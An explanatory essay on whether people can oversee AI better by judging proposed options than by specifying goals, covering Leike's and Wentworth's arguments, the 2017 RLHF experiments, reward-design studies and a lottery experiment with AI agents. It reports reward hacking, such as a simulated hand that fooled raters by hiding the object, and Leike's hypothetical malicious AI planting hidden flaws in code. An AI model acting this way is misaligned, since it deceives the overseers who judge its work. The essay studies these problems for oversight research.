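# When judging AI-proposed options is easier than specifying what you want

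## The claim that judging is easier, and how to test it

Anyone who builds or uses an AI system has to convey to it what counts as a good result. They can specify this in advance with an instruction, a list of weights or a reward function (a formula that scores every outcome, which the system is trained to maximise). Or they can let the system propose options and have a person rate them, compare them or pick one. Much of chatbots' behaviour comes from this second approach, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's outputs and the model is trained to produce outputs they would rate highly.

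The approach assumes that people can recognise a good option more easily than they can describe or make one. This assumption matters a lot in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because in some plans for overseeing very capable systems, the AI does most of the work and people judge it. If judging is also hard, those plans may fail.

### Leike's argument

Jan Leike's essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) argues that evaluation is generally easier than generation, using examples from many areas. Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research. People would then only have to evaluate the research, which he thought "a lot easier" than producing it.

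Leike begins with formal problems, such as finding a proof, where checking an answer usually takes far less work than finding one. Spectators who could never play football professionally can still tell who is winning a match, and Leike argues that any sport worth watching must have this property. Shoppers can compare two smartphones without being able to build either. Employers judge their staff with a small fraction of the effort the staff put into the work. Leike reasons that if these judgments were uninformative, promotions and dismissals would be more or less random, and firms that didn't bother with them would outcompete the rest. He also cites academic peer review, where reviewers spend hours on papers that took months to write.

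These examples are not equally strong. A football spectator reads the score off a board, and the rules settle in advance what winning is. The argument about employers shows, at most, that their judgments beat chance. The case of consumer products holds for some goods and fails for others, as Leike himself points out. Nutritional supplements often lack the benefits and the ingredients that their makers claim, and buyers can't find out without a laboratory, so poor products flood the market. (How often buyers of more ordinary goods miss flaws is a matter of dispute between two other alignment researchers, John Wentworth and Paul Christiano.)

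Leike also lists tasks where the principle fails. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given signature is really yours. Encrypting a picture of a dog takes a moment, but a judge can't tell whether a block of encrypted data contains a dog without the key, which only the maker has.

Adversarial inputs, meaning options built to mislead the judge, can also make judging harder. Go programs that outplay every human still have simple weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. Leike imagines a malicious AI that writes training code and plants a hidden flaw purely by manipulating the source of random numbers. A reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it. Judging may also get harder when the judge can't try the option out. Running code is a good way to check it, but not if the code might break out of its test environment, and Leike concedes that rewriting such code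 from scratch could be less work than finding the flaw. Still, he thinks his examples strongly suggest, but don't prove, that judging alignment research is easier than doing it.

### P versus NP

Leike's formal examples rely on the open problem of whether P equals NP. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, explains the problem with an example from Facebook. Suppose you know who is friends with whom, and you want to find 300 users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But given 300 names, a computer can check all 44,850 pairs almost instantly. Roughly, P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution quickly. "Quickly" means that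 the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. If P equalled NP, every solution that is quick to check would also be quick to find. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

In October 2026, the gap between finding a solution and checking one turned out to be smaller for 3-SAT than researchers had assumed. 3-SAT asks whether some set of values makes a logical formula true, where the formula consists of many short clauses that must all be true, and each clause joins three true-or-false variables (or their negations) with "or". A computer can check a proposed set of values by reading through the formula once. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, was the conjecture that every method for solving 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs at least about $2^{cn}$ steps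 in the worst case, for some constant $c$ above zero, so that some fixed number of extra variables always doubles the work. OpenAI refuted this with an algorithm whose running time Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives as roughly $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. The exponent grows a little more slowly than $n$. Anthropic also published a refutation, in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and credited the discovery to an internal Claude model.

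So finding solutions to 3-SAT takes less time than people believed, but by any method now known it still takes far longer than checking them. The new running time grows faster than any fixed power of $n$, and Fortnow notes that the algorithm gives nothing new for other NP problems such as the travelling salesman. The algorithm also has no practical use. Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes any input that could fit in a computer's memory.

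The refutation barely changed belief in P ≠ NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that it had lowered his confidence from 97% to 95%, and that he returned to 96% in November after Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture. Still, the episode is a reason to treat Leike's formal examples with some care. When people say a solution is hard to generate, they often mean that nobody has yet found an easier way, and AI systems are now finding easier ways.

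### A program that halts

John Wentworth objects in his post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the intuition comes from a biased sample. NP contains, more or less by definition, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. P ≠ NP would therefore establish only that checking is easier than finding among problems where checking is easy, which he calls "rather a less impressive claim".

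He offers a counterexample in which generating is trivial but judging is impossible in the general case. A beginner can write a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever, by having it print one word and then stop. But no method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. If one existed, you could write a program that applied the method to its own code and then did the opposite of what the method predicted, so the method would be wrong about that program.

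One commenter under the post replied that people who delegate work are not in this position. They only have to deal with the program in front of them, not every possible program, and they can send it back. Suppose the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If someone delivers a pile of 6.0000001 inches, you would need very precise instruments to judge it, but you could instead ask for a taller pile. Similarly, you can ask the program's author for a program that more obviously halts. Another commenter said that the author ought to supply a proof, and that the judge can reject any program whose proof is too hard to follow. A proof can make judging much easier. For example, it is very hard to tell from the product of two large primes alone that it has exactly two prime factors, but easy to check if the author supplies the primes.

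The reply works well when the proposer (the person or AI system that supplies the options) doesn't want to deceive. The rejoinder in the thread was that the halting example is really a warning about adversaries. A proposer that optimises against the judge will look for a program that seems certain to halt but doesn't, rather than a pile of sand that looks borderline. The first commenter answered that a hidden flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out, so other AI systems could help people by pointing out flaws. But a third participant noted that confirming a particular flaw is much easier than confirming that no flaws are left.

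Wentworth's example shows that the principle does not always hold. It matters less for ordinary delegation, because there the judge sets the terms and can refuse anything too obscure to assess. Judging is still seriously difficult when the claim is that nothing anywhere is wrong, such as that a piece of software is secure, or when the proposer has a reason to hide things.

### Judging instead of specifying

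Leike and Wentworth both compare judging with generation, though Leike calls judging "evaluation" and Wentworth calls it "verification". This comparison leaves out specifying what you want, which is the alternative to judging that people face when an AI system does the generating.

A baker who needs a logo could generate one by drawing it, specify one by writing a brief (old-fashioned, warm colours, no ears of wheat), or judge ten drafts and choose one. She is probably much better at choosing logos than at drawing them, and Leike's examples illustrate this kind of difference. But if a machine does the drawing, her drawing skill doesn't matter. She needs to know whether she'd get a better logo by spending half an hour choosing among drafts or by spending it on a better brief. She can't learn that from evidence that critics can't paint or that football fans can't play.

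The mathematical examples also don't show whether the baker will find judging easier than specifying. Each one starts with a complete and exact description of what the searcher wants, such as "300 users who are all friends with each other" or "a program that halts". The searcher only has to find something that fits the description or check whether something does. The baker has no such description. The hope behind RLHF is that she doesn't need one, because her reactions to particular logos contain information that she couldn't have put into the brief.

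Judging and specifying also go wrong in different ways. A brief applies to every logo that could exist, so if the baker leaves out a requirement, a terrible logo she never imagined can satisfy every word of it. When she judges drafts, she can choose only from the option set, meaning all the drafts she sees for this one decision. If all ten are bad, even perfect judgment gets her only the least bad one. Judging doesn't fully protect her against omissions either. If it doesn't occur to her that the logo has to be legible on a phone screen, she may well choose one that isn't.

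In practice, people combine specifying and judging. The proposer needed at least a rough brief to produce the ten drafts, and after seeing them the baker may write a better brief. So it makes more sense to ask how much a person gains by looking at actual options for a given kind of decision, and what she might lose, than to ask which method is better overall.

### Easier is not the same as easy

"Judging is easier than generating" is a comparison, and it can be true when both are hard. A shopper might miss several faults in a refrigerator, but noticing them would still be far easier than building a better refrigerator. For many purposes, the comparison is enough to make delegation worthwhile. But someone deciding whether AI-written code is safe to run needs to know whether her judgment is good enough, even if writing the code would have been harder.

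"Easier" can also mean either less effort or fewer errors. In the 3-SAT example the check is always correct, so only the effort varies. When people judge, both vary. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, one side argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing it only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review if a missed error carried the death penalty. The other side answered that under the same penalty nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegating to AI only requires a meaningful probability of catching bad work.

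Whether a meaningful probability is enough depends on how much harm a miss would do. It may be enough for a chatbot's everyday answers, since the mistakes are small and feedback keeps coming. It is much less reassuring if a single bad piece of code could do lasting damage. In either case, speed alone is weak evidence. A person who picks an option in one minute instead of spending an hour writing an instruction has saved 59 minutes, but she may not have ended up with something better.

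### Preferences that form when someone asks

The psychologist Paul Slovic, among others, has argued that people often don't have a preference until they are asked for one. So far we have assumed that the baker already has one, and that briefs and choices are better or worse ways of finding it out. People do have firm preferences about some things, mostly familiar ones. But when a choice is new or complicated, they frequently have no stored answer, so they construct one from whatever the question brings to mind, such as the other options on display, the scale on which they have to answer, or whichever attribute (a respect in which options differ, like price or size) is easiest to compare. A different question can then produce a different answer, even though neither the person nor the options have changed.

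Suppose you ask a tenant how much extra rent a balcony would be worth to her. She has to think in money, and probably starts from her current rent. If you instead show her two flats, a cheaper one without a balcony and a more expensive one with a balcony, she may picture summer evenings. Her two answers might well conflict. On Slovic's view, it would be a mistake to ask which answer matches the value she puts on balconies, because she may not have had one until someone asked.

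This makes it harder to compare judging with specifying. Economists distinguish stated preferences (what people say they want) from revealed preferences (what their choices imply they want). If people construct their preferences as they respond, their choices aren't automatically a better guide to what they want than their statements, because choices also depend partly on how the options were arranged. The proposer therefore has some influence over what people come to want, as well as over what they get.

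### What counts as judging well

Researchers therefore can't settle the matter by asking people whether they like what they chose. Satisfaction is worth measuring, but it differs from decision quality, which is how good the chosen option is by a standard other than satisfaction. Studies of human choice and of AI oversight have used several such standards.

The most modest test is whether a person's ratings or stated priorities predict what she later chooses from new options. This suits matters of taste, where nobody else can correct her. But it tests only consistency, so it would miss a mistake she makes both times.

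Dominance is a stricter test. An option is dominated if some other option is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one, like a train ticket that costs more than an otherwise identical ticket. Someone who buys the more expensive ticket has made a mistake, and you can tell knowing only that she would rather keep her money. But the test only works when one option dominates another. If the more expensive ticket is for a faster train, neither ticket dominates, so the test can't show whether buying it was a mistake.

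Some tasks come with a measured score, such as the points in a video game. Researchers can hide the score from the judges and then see whether their judgments led to high scores. Other tasks have a known right answer, such as the solution to a sum or the location of a bug that the experimenter planted in a program. Known answers provide the cleanest way to count errors. But a score may leave out part of what people care about. Right answers are available only for problems that somebody has already solved, while the hardest oversight problems involve work that nobody can yet check.

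The remaining test is to compare later results. Researchers carry out the option that people chose and some that they rejected, then see which did better. This comes closest to what people want to know when they delegate a task, but it is usually the slowest and most expensive thing to measure. It can also fail. Leike discusses a hypothetical AI system that designs a new drug by predicting its effects on the body, but can't explain why the drug works. People could judge the drug only by running trials, which wouldn't detect side effects that take too long to appear.

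## Teaching a simulated robot a backflip by comparing clips

RLHF took its modern form in an experiment with simulated robots and old video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to watch pairs of short clips and pick the better one, then trained software on their choices. The best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. OpenAI's blog post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), called a backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify".

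### Writing a reward for a backflip

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, and training shifts its behaviour towards whatever collects the most total reward. The reward function calculates the reward at each moment from what the agent observes and does. In a video game, the reward can be the points scored. A backflip has no built-in score, so someone has to write a formula for the reward.

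The formula has to define a backflip using the numbers the simulator provides, such as the height of the robot's body and how fast each part is turning. Rewarding only a full backward turn that ends upright would be accurate, but a robot that starts by moving at random would almost never get the reward, so it would have nothing to learn from. Designers therefore usually reward partial progress, which can encourage the wrong behavior. For example, if the formula rewards only backward rotation, the robot might score highest by rolling along the floor.

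OpenAI's staff did write a backflip reward by hand:

$$r = b\,(1 + 0.3h + 0.1v + 0.05s)$$

Here $b$ is the speed of backward rotation, $h$ is the robot's height, $v$ measures how strongly the motors drive the joints, and $s$ is the robot's backward speed. The reward increases with rotation speed, and increases more when the robot is high up. The formula has no term for completing the turn or landing on the foot. It took two hours to write and produced a backflip, though OpenAI thought the flip "a lot less elegant" than the one learned from human choices.

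### From choices to a reward function

Christiano and colleagues replaced the written formula with a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's choices how much reward to give. Training is a loop:

1. The agent acts in the simulation, at first more or less at random.
2. A person sees two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long. She picks the better one, calls a tie or says that she can't tell.
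3. The software adjusts the reward model so that it predicts more reward for the clips people chose than for the ones they rejected.
4. The agent trains on the predicted reward, and its new behaviour supplies new clips.

Step 3 needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Add up the predicted reward over each clip, and call the totals $R_1$ and $R_2$. The model's probability that a person will prefer clip 1 is then

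$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

Only the difference between the totals matters. If the model predicts 3 for the first clip and 2 for the second, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. With equal totals it is 50%, and with a difference of 3 it is about 95%. The gap between two chess players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other in much the same way.

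Fitting the model means making the choices people made as probable as possible. Suppose the person in the example picks the second clip, to which the model gave only a 27% chance. The software then raises the predicted reward for what happened in the second clip and lowers it for what happened in the first. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since raters sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. This assumption lowers the first clip's 73% chance to about 71% and caps the probability of any choice at 95%.

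To save the raters' time, the researchers trained several reward models at once and asked mainly about pairs of clips on which the models disagreed. They also kept asking throughout training. When they instead collected all the choices at the start, in a test where a program supplied them, the agent sometimes behaved bizarrely. In the table-tennis game Pong, for example, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

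### What the comparisons achieved

The robot learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, while it practised for about 70 simulated hours. Giving this feedback took less than half as long as writing a reward by hand, and the resulting backflip looked better. However, this is only one behaviour. The researchers also gave the feedback themselves, although DeepMind (2017), whose staff worked on the project with OpenAI's, advertised that 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert was sometimes enough. They compared the two backflips by eye, which favours the robot that people had trained by eye.

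The tasks that already had a score provide better evidence. On eight simulated robot tasks, the researchers hid the score from the agent and collected 700 human comparisons per task, mostly from contractors who took three to five seconds over each. The agents did nearly as well as agents trained directly on the score. For a four-legged robot called Ant, training on human choices worked better than training on choices calculated from the score, apparently because the researchers had told raters to prefer a robot standing upright.

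Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, raters tended to favour any progress towards overtaking another car, and the agent trained on their choices did better than one trained by a standard method on the game's own score. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human choices never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human raters came from a single training run, so luck could explain some of the differences.

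The contractors received written instructions, which for Hopper's ordinary task were to prefer the robot whose centre moved further to the right and to break ties by height. Someone had already specified the goal in a sentence or two, and the comparisons turned it into a reward for every moment. The scored tasks are therefore good evidence that judging can replace writing a formula, but they provide little evidence about people who don't yet know what they want.

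### Errors in hand-written rewards

OpenAI's staff got their formula to work, but people who write reward functions often don't. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people with research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent in a very simple game. The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and should spend as many steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. Participants set four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings, and could train agents and revise their choices as they went. One correct answer was 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise.

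Sixteen of the 30 (53%) submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout of the grid, an agent that maximised the reward would stay fed less than it could have. Twenty-five of the submissions worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners.

One participant gave the agent 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The agent can get the most reward by staying at the water and drinking forever, collecting 0.3 on every step and never eating, even though the ranking of the four situations looks reasonable. Of the 30 participants, 83% chose rewards by judging how good each situation was in itself. Only about 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

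Participants also fitted their reward functions too closely to the algorithm they were using. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and ended with one that worked in at least the easier layouts, 15 had passed over an earlier version that did much better with another standard algorithm. Such trial and error is common. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners had used it for their latest reward function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same for all eight self-driving publications whose authors described their process.

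A failure rate above half is high for a game with only four numbers to set. But the participants were mostly students who had an hour, and nobody in the study tried to teach the same task by comparing clips. Clips might not have prevented the most common mistake. Someone watching two seconds of play might also prefer an agent drinking to one wandering across the grid, and Booth and colleagues cite earlier work in which non-experts who gave feedback to an agent were just as short-sighted.

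Writing a reward function isn't always so hard. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) found that in simple tasks, people without AI expertise wrote correct reward functions about as often as they correctly described the end state they wanted, though they strongly preferred describing the end state.

### The hand in front of the object

OpenAI's post also describes a case in which raters misjudged what they saw. The researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, but the agent learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The raters approved these clips, the reward model learned to predict reward for them, and further training produced more of the same behavior. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters estimate depth.

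A backflip is easy to judge because a clip of a second or two shows everything that matters: whether the robot's body goes all the way round and whether it lands upright. Whether a hand is holding something is harder to judge, because that depends on depth and contact, which a flat image can hide. If the information wasn't on the screen, more careful raters wouldn't have helped much, and more comparisons from the same angle would probably have reinforced the illusion that the hand was holding the object.

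Christiano and colleagues also designed the questions to make judging easier. They used pairs because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. The reward model learned much less from single frames than from clips, and with very short clips the raters spent most of their time working out what was going on. Longer clips were more informative but took longer to watch, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which the time raters needed grew in proportion to the length of the clip.

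The researchers also changed the scoring of the robot tasks in a way that makes the results look better. The standard scores include a penalty for using large motor forces, which the researchers removed because raters can't see forces. That was fair if the aim was to test whether the method could learn what people see, but it means that the score the agents nearly matched excluded something the clips couldn't show.

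### Written rewards against comparisons since 2017

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on the same task. In the game Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to land on a pad, and the reward is a weighted sum of eight terms. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of clips. Eleven practitioners then saw 15 of the pairs and tried to set the eight weights by hand to match that researcher's preferences. Six of the practitioners also saw a running score of how well their weights agreed with the comparisons. The researchers also used software to fit the weights to all 148 comparisons, with either the 2017 formula or a new method that gives less influence to choices that don't fit the model. They trained new agents on every resulting reward function.

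| How the weights were set | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|
| By hand, without the agreement score | 20% |
| By hand, with the agreement score | 63% |
| Fitted to comparisons, 2017 formula | 50% |
| Fitted to comparisons, new method | 70% |
| The game's standard reward | 100% |

Fitting the weights to comparisons clearly saved labour, since the practitioners changed their weights more than 40 times on average. The evidence on quality is weaker. Only five people worked without the agreement score. Their success rate averaged 20%, with a standard error of 20%, which is what you would get if one of them had succeeded every time and the other four never had. The gap between the two fitting methods could easily be chance. The standard reward, which people also wrote, beat everything else, so comparisons are a poor substitute for a formula that somebody has already got right.

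*Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (Clark, Hejna and Sadigh, 2025) tested three ways to get a four-legged robot to walk in a "happy" or "scared" manner. In the first, the user described the manner in ordinary language and a language model chose the gait settings. In the second, the user ranked a few randomly generated gaits. In the third, the language model proposed several gaits to fit the user's description, and the user ranked those.

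In simulation, where a program that knew the right answer did the ranking, the average error was 0.821 for language alone, 0.455 for ranking random gaits and 0.223 for the combination. Five people also tried the methods on a real robot, ranking four gaits at a time, and rated the results out of 7. The combination got 5.5, ranking random gaits got 4.0 and a description alone got 3.9. Letting people give the language model further verbal corrections raised the description-only rating to just 4.2. The study is tiny, but the pattern makes sense, because ranking four random gaits doesn't help much if none of them looks happy, and a rough description gives the judge better candidates.

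The other big change is that language models can now write the reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes systems in which a model proposes reward code, trains an agent with it, checks the results and revises the code. These rewards typically work far better than those people write. This weakens the 2017 argument that comparisons save people from writing formulas, since a model can now write them, but a person or another system still has to judge whether the resulting behaviour is right.

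Watching the behaviour still seems to help catch movements that earn reward without doing what was asked. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) point out in *ROOT* that a robot dog told to trot may pull itself along with its front legs and drag the back ones, yet earn plenty of reward for moving forward. Their system has an AI model watch videos of the robot and suggest changes to the reward code. On three unusual gaits, a version without memory of earlier attempts scored 11% on average for correct leg movements, and 2% when the researchers also removed the video feedback. People preferred the full system's gaits to those of rival methods in 51–63% of comparisons, a fairly small advantage.

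But videos still don't show everything that matters. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched videos of trained robots and rated whether each had completed its task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's score on simple tasks such as pressing a button, but only 0.36 on tasks that involve assisting patients, where success can depend on how hard the robot presses. One robot that scored well at scratching an itch pushed on the patient's arm at one point with a force of more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. A reward formula can include a force that viewers can't see, but only if its writer thinks of it, and the one this robot scored well on evidently didn't penalise the force enough.

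For humanoid robots the correlation was even lower, at 0.26, but the raters may not be to blame. Speed is hard to judge from a video of a robot with a strange gait, and *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) warns that volunteers can misjudge the speed of humanoids running in different directions. The benchmark's score was also flawed. The researchers scripted one robot to hop backwards and another to rock in place, and both earned about as much reward as the trained robots that were supposed to be walking or crawling. When a rater and a score disagree, we need further evidence to tell which is wrong.

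AI judges have the same trouble with camera angles. In the same study, a model rated clips in which the angle hid the outcome the model was supposed to assess. The researchers noticed this when they watched the clips themselves, and they rendered them again from a better angle.

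## Choosing between lotteries or writing instructions for an AI agent

The people who compared clips of robots mostly worked towards a goal that the researchers had set, but an AI agent that books flights or manages savings for someone has to find out what that person likes. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and may get one with an extremely long layover, which she didn't think to rule out. The paper's experiment tested whether an agent predicts a person's choices better from her written instructions or from a record of her earlier choices.

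### Thirteen lotteries and a prompt

Each of the 267 participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. One pair offered $3 for certain or an 80% chance of $4. Other lotteries had up to four possible prizes, and in a few pairs one option was obviously better. Participants could also see five statistics for each lottery, including its average payment and how much the payment varied.

Participants then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them. They had to spend at least a minute on that page and could look back at their 13 choices while they wrote. Later they made 13 new choices. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the record of a participant's first 13 choices, and another copy only that participant's prompt. Each copy predicted the participant's new choices, and its match rate is the share it got right.

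Participants had a reason to take both tasks seriously because Ellis and Huang played out one lottery per person for real money, drawn at random either from her own new choices or from the choices an agent had made for her. They didn't tell participants that they would score the agents against the new choices, in case people tried to make those choices match what they had written.

### A gap of three percentage points

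The agent with the choices had an average match rate of 74%, and the agent with the prompt had 71%, a difference of about 0.4 lotteries out of 13. An agent with neither reached 65%, presumably because some lotteries were plainly better than their alternatives and most people dislike risk. So the prompts improved the match rate about two-thirds as much as the choices did.

An agent with only two suitably chosen earlier choices did as well as the agent with the prompt. You would have to know which two to use, but it is still remarkably little information. An April 2026 version of the paper, which covers 147 people, helps to explain how so little could be enough. Ellis and Huang fitted a standard economic formula to each person's first 13 choices. It gives a prize of $x$ dollars the utility

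$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-\rho}}{1-\rho}$$

where utility is how much the prize is worth to the person and $\rho$ is how much she dislikes risk. If $\rho$ is 0, every dollar is worth as much to her as the last. If it is higher, each extra dollar is worth a little less. The expected utility $EU$ of a lottery is the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their chances. The probability that she picks one lottery over another follows the same rule that Christiano and colleagues used for clips, with the difference in expected utility, multiplied by a number $\mu$ for how consistently she chooses, in place of the difference in reward.

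Two numbers per person were enough to predict 76% of the new choices, about the same as the 75% that the agent given the choices predicted in that version. When a person's taste depends on little more than how much risk she will accept, a couple of well-chosen questions can reveal most of it.

The formula also shows why no agent could have come close to 100%. Most participants were moderately risk-averse, and a person with that group's median values ($\rho = 0.35$ and $\mu = 5.9$) would choose the certain $3 over the 80% chance of $4 only about 64% of the time. Even an agent that knew both values exactly would be wrong about that choice more than a third of the time.

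### What the prompts left out

Better prompts than the ones people wrote were possible. In the April version, Ellis and Huang gave Claude each person's first 13 choices and the same instructions that people had received, and had it write a description of that person's preferences. An agent that saw only this description did about as well as one that saw the choices themselves.

| What the predictions used | Match rate (147 people) |
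|---|---|
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| Her prompt and her choices | 72% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from her choices | 74% |
| Her choices | 75% |
| The economic formula, fitted to her choices | 76% |

So a paragraph of English can convey the information, but the participants' own paragraphs often didn't. When Ellis and Huang used the prompts to predict the first 13 choices, which participants had in front of them as they wrote, the match rate was only 69%, so changes of mind between the two rounds don't explain the shortfall.

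Writing a good description of someone's choices can be hard for AI models too. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its prompts were no better than the participants' own. But when GPT-5.4 worked from the descriptions Claude had written, the advantage over participants' prompts returned.

The prompts did worst for people whose choices are hard to put into a simple rule. For example, someone might prefer $3 for sure to an 80% chance of $4. Dividing both chances by four gives a 25% chance of $3 and a 20% chance of $4. Under the formula, she should still prefer the chance of $3, because if $u(3) > 0.8\,u(4)$, then $0.25\,u(3) > 0.2\,u(4)$ (counting a prize of nothing as zero). But many people switch to the chance of $4. Ellis and Huang included sets of questions that could reveal such a reversal, and 76% of the 147 people showed at least one.

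The two agents did equally well for people who showed no reversals. Each reversal lowered the match rate by 2.2 percentage points for the agent with the choices and by 4.4 points for the agent with the prompt. Some reversals are probably just inconsistency, which makes anyone harder to predict. But a prompt such as "play it safe" also can't convey that the writer does so only when one option is nearly certain.

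Giving Claude both the prompt and the choices didn't help, as the table shows. When the two sources pointed to different lotteries, which happened in 25% of cases, Claude followed the prompt 66% of the time, although the choices were the better guide. GPT-5.4 followed the choices more often, in 48% of such cases, and did about as well with both sources as with the choices alone. Ellis and Huang point out that you might want an agent to put explicit instructions first for safety, but here doing so made the agent's predictions slightly worse.

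### Knowing which method to use

Individual results varied a lot around the averages. In the sample of 267, the choices worked better for 46% of people, the prompt worked better for 28%, and the two tied for 27% (the figures are rounded). Participants also had to decide which of the two to send to an agent that might choose for them, so Ellis and Huang could see whether people knew which worked better for them.

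In the April version, 59% of participants sent their choices rather than their instructions, and 85% picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. But 35% picked the one that did worse. Tossing a coin would have been about as good. Given the split in the larger sample, it would pick the worse agent for 37% of people. Always sending the choices would have meant picking the worse agent for only 28%.

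Luck could explain why the agent given written instructions came out ahead for 28% of people. The two agents disagreed about roughly three of the 13 lotteries per person, so a single lottery often decided which agent did better. If choices were a slightly better guide for everybody, by the same small margin, a rough calculation suggests that luck alone would still put the written instructions ahead for nearly three people in ten. The result therefore doesn't show that some people are better at writing instructions than at choosing, and participants could hardly have predicted an outcome that depended so much on luck.

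Luck doesn't explain how confident people were. People who sent their prompts expected them to beat their own choices by an average of 7.3 percentage points, but the prompts did 4.1 points worse. When participants explained their decision, 77% mentioned how capable the AI was, but only half mentioned their own ability to communicate what they wanted.

### Later choices as the standard

Ellis and Huang measured success by whether an agent predicted what a person chose later. That standard may favour the agent given choices over the one given written instructions, because it rewards repeating the person's mistakes. One of the later questions included a dominated option, a lottery with a 30% chance of $2, a 50% chance of $1 and a 20% chance of nothing. The other lottery guaranteed at least $1 and had a 50% chance of paying $3. If a tired participant picked the worse lottery, an agent that followed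 her sensible written rule and picked the better one would be marked wrong.

A person may also prefer her rule to her choices. In *Identifying Rule-Based Rationality* (Halevy and Mayraz, 2022), participants divided money among investments case by case and also designed a simple rule for doing so. They then chose which method to use for further problems. Most chose the rule, and savings in time or mental effort didn't explain why. Scoring the rules by how well they reproduced case-by-case choices would have penalized people for using the method they preferred. If people construct their preferences when asked, as Slovic argues, then neither the prompt nor the later choices automatically show what they truly want.

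The later questions also resembled the earlier ones. Two were earlier pairs with the prizes multiplied by ten, and several others were slightly altered versions of earlier pairs. An agent could do well on these by copying the person's earlier answer. The great advantage of written instructions is that they can cover situations that haven't come up yet, but this experiment did little to test that.

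Other parts of the design helped participants write their prompts. They wrote them right after making 13 choices, with those choices on screen, and they already had terms for describing average payments and variability. Most people who instruct an AI agent have no such preparation. Prompts written without it would probably have done worse, but Ellis and Huang didn't test that.

The experimenters also chose the options, taking many of the pairs from earlier research on attitudes to risk. An AI proposer would have to work out which pairs to show, and it could waste the person's time on uninformative ones or pick pairs that steered her. The agents chose between only two lotteries at a time, so they couldn't search through thousands of options and find one that met the instructions in an unwelcome way, which is how the traveller ended up with a terrible layover. The experiment is therefore good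 evidence about how much a person's choices convey about her taste, but weak evidence about which method better protects her when she forgets a requirement.

### Inferring weights from judged products

Companies have the same problem when they want to know what customers care about. Market researchers can infer it with conjoint analysis, which Eggers, Sattler and colleagues describe in *Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* as a way to discover how much each attribute adds to a product's overall value. Researchers show people descriptions of whole products and ask them to rate or rank the products, as in early versions of the method, or to choose among them, as in many newer ones.

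Imagine that a student is choosing between two laptops that differ only in price and battery life. She picks the one that lasts four hours longer when it costs £50 or £100 more, but switches once the difference reaches £150. Four extra hours are therefore worth somewhere between £100 and £150 to her, although nobody asked her to name a sum. With more attributes, the researcher assumes that the value of a product is a weighted sum,

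$$V = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

where each $x$ is how well the product does on one attribute and each $w$ is how much the person cares about that attribute. Software then finds the weights that best fit her judgments.

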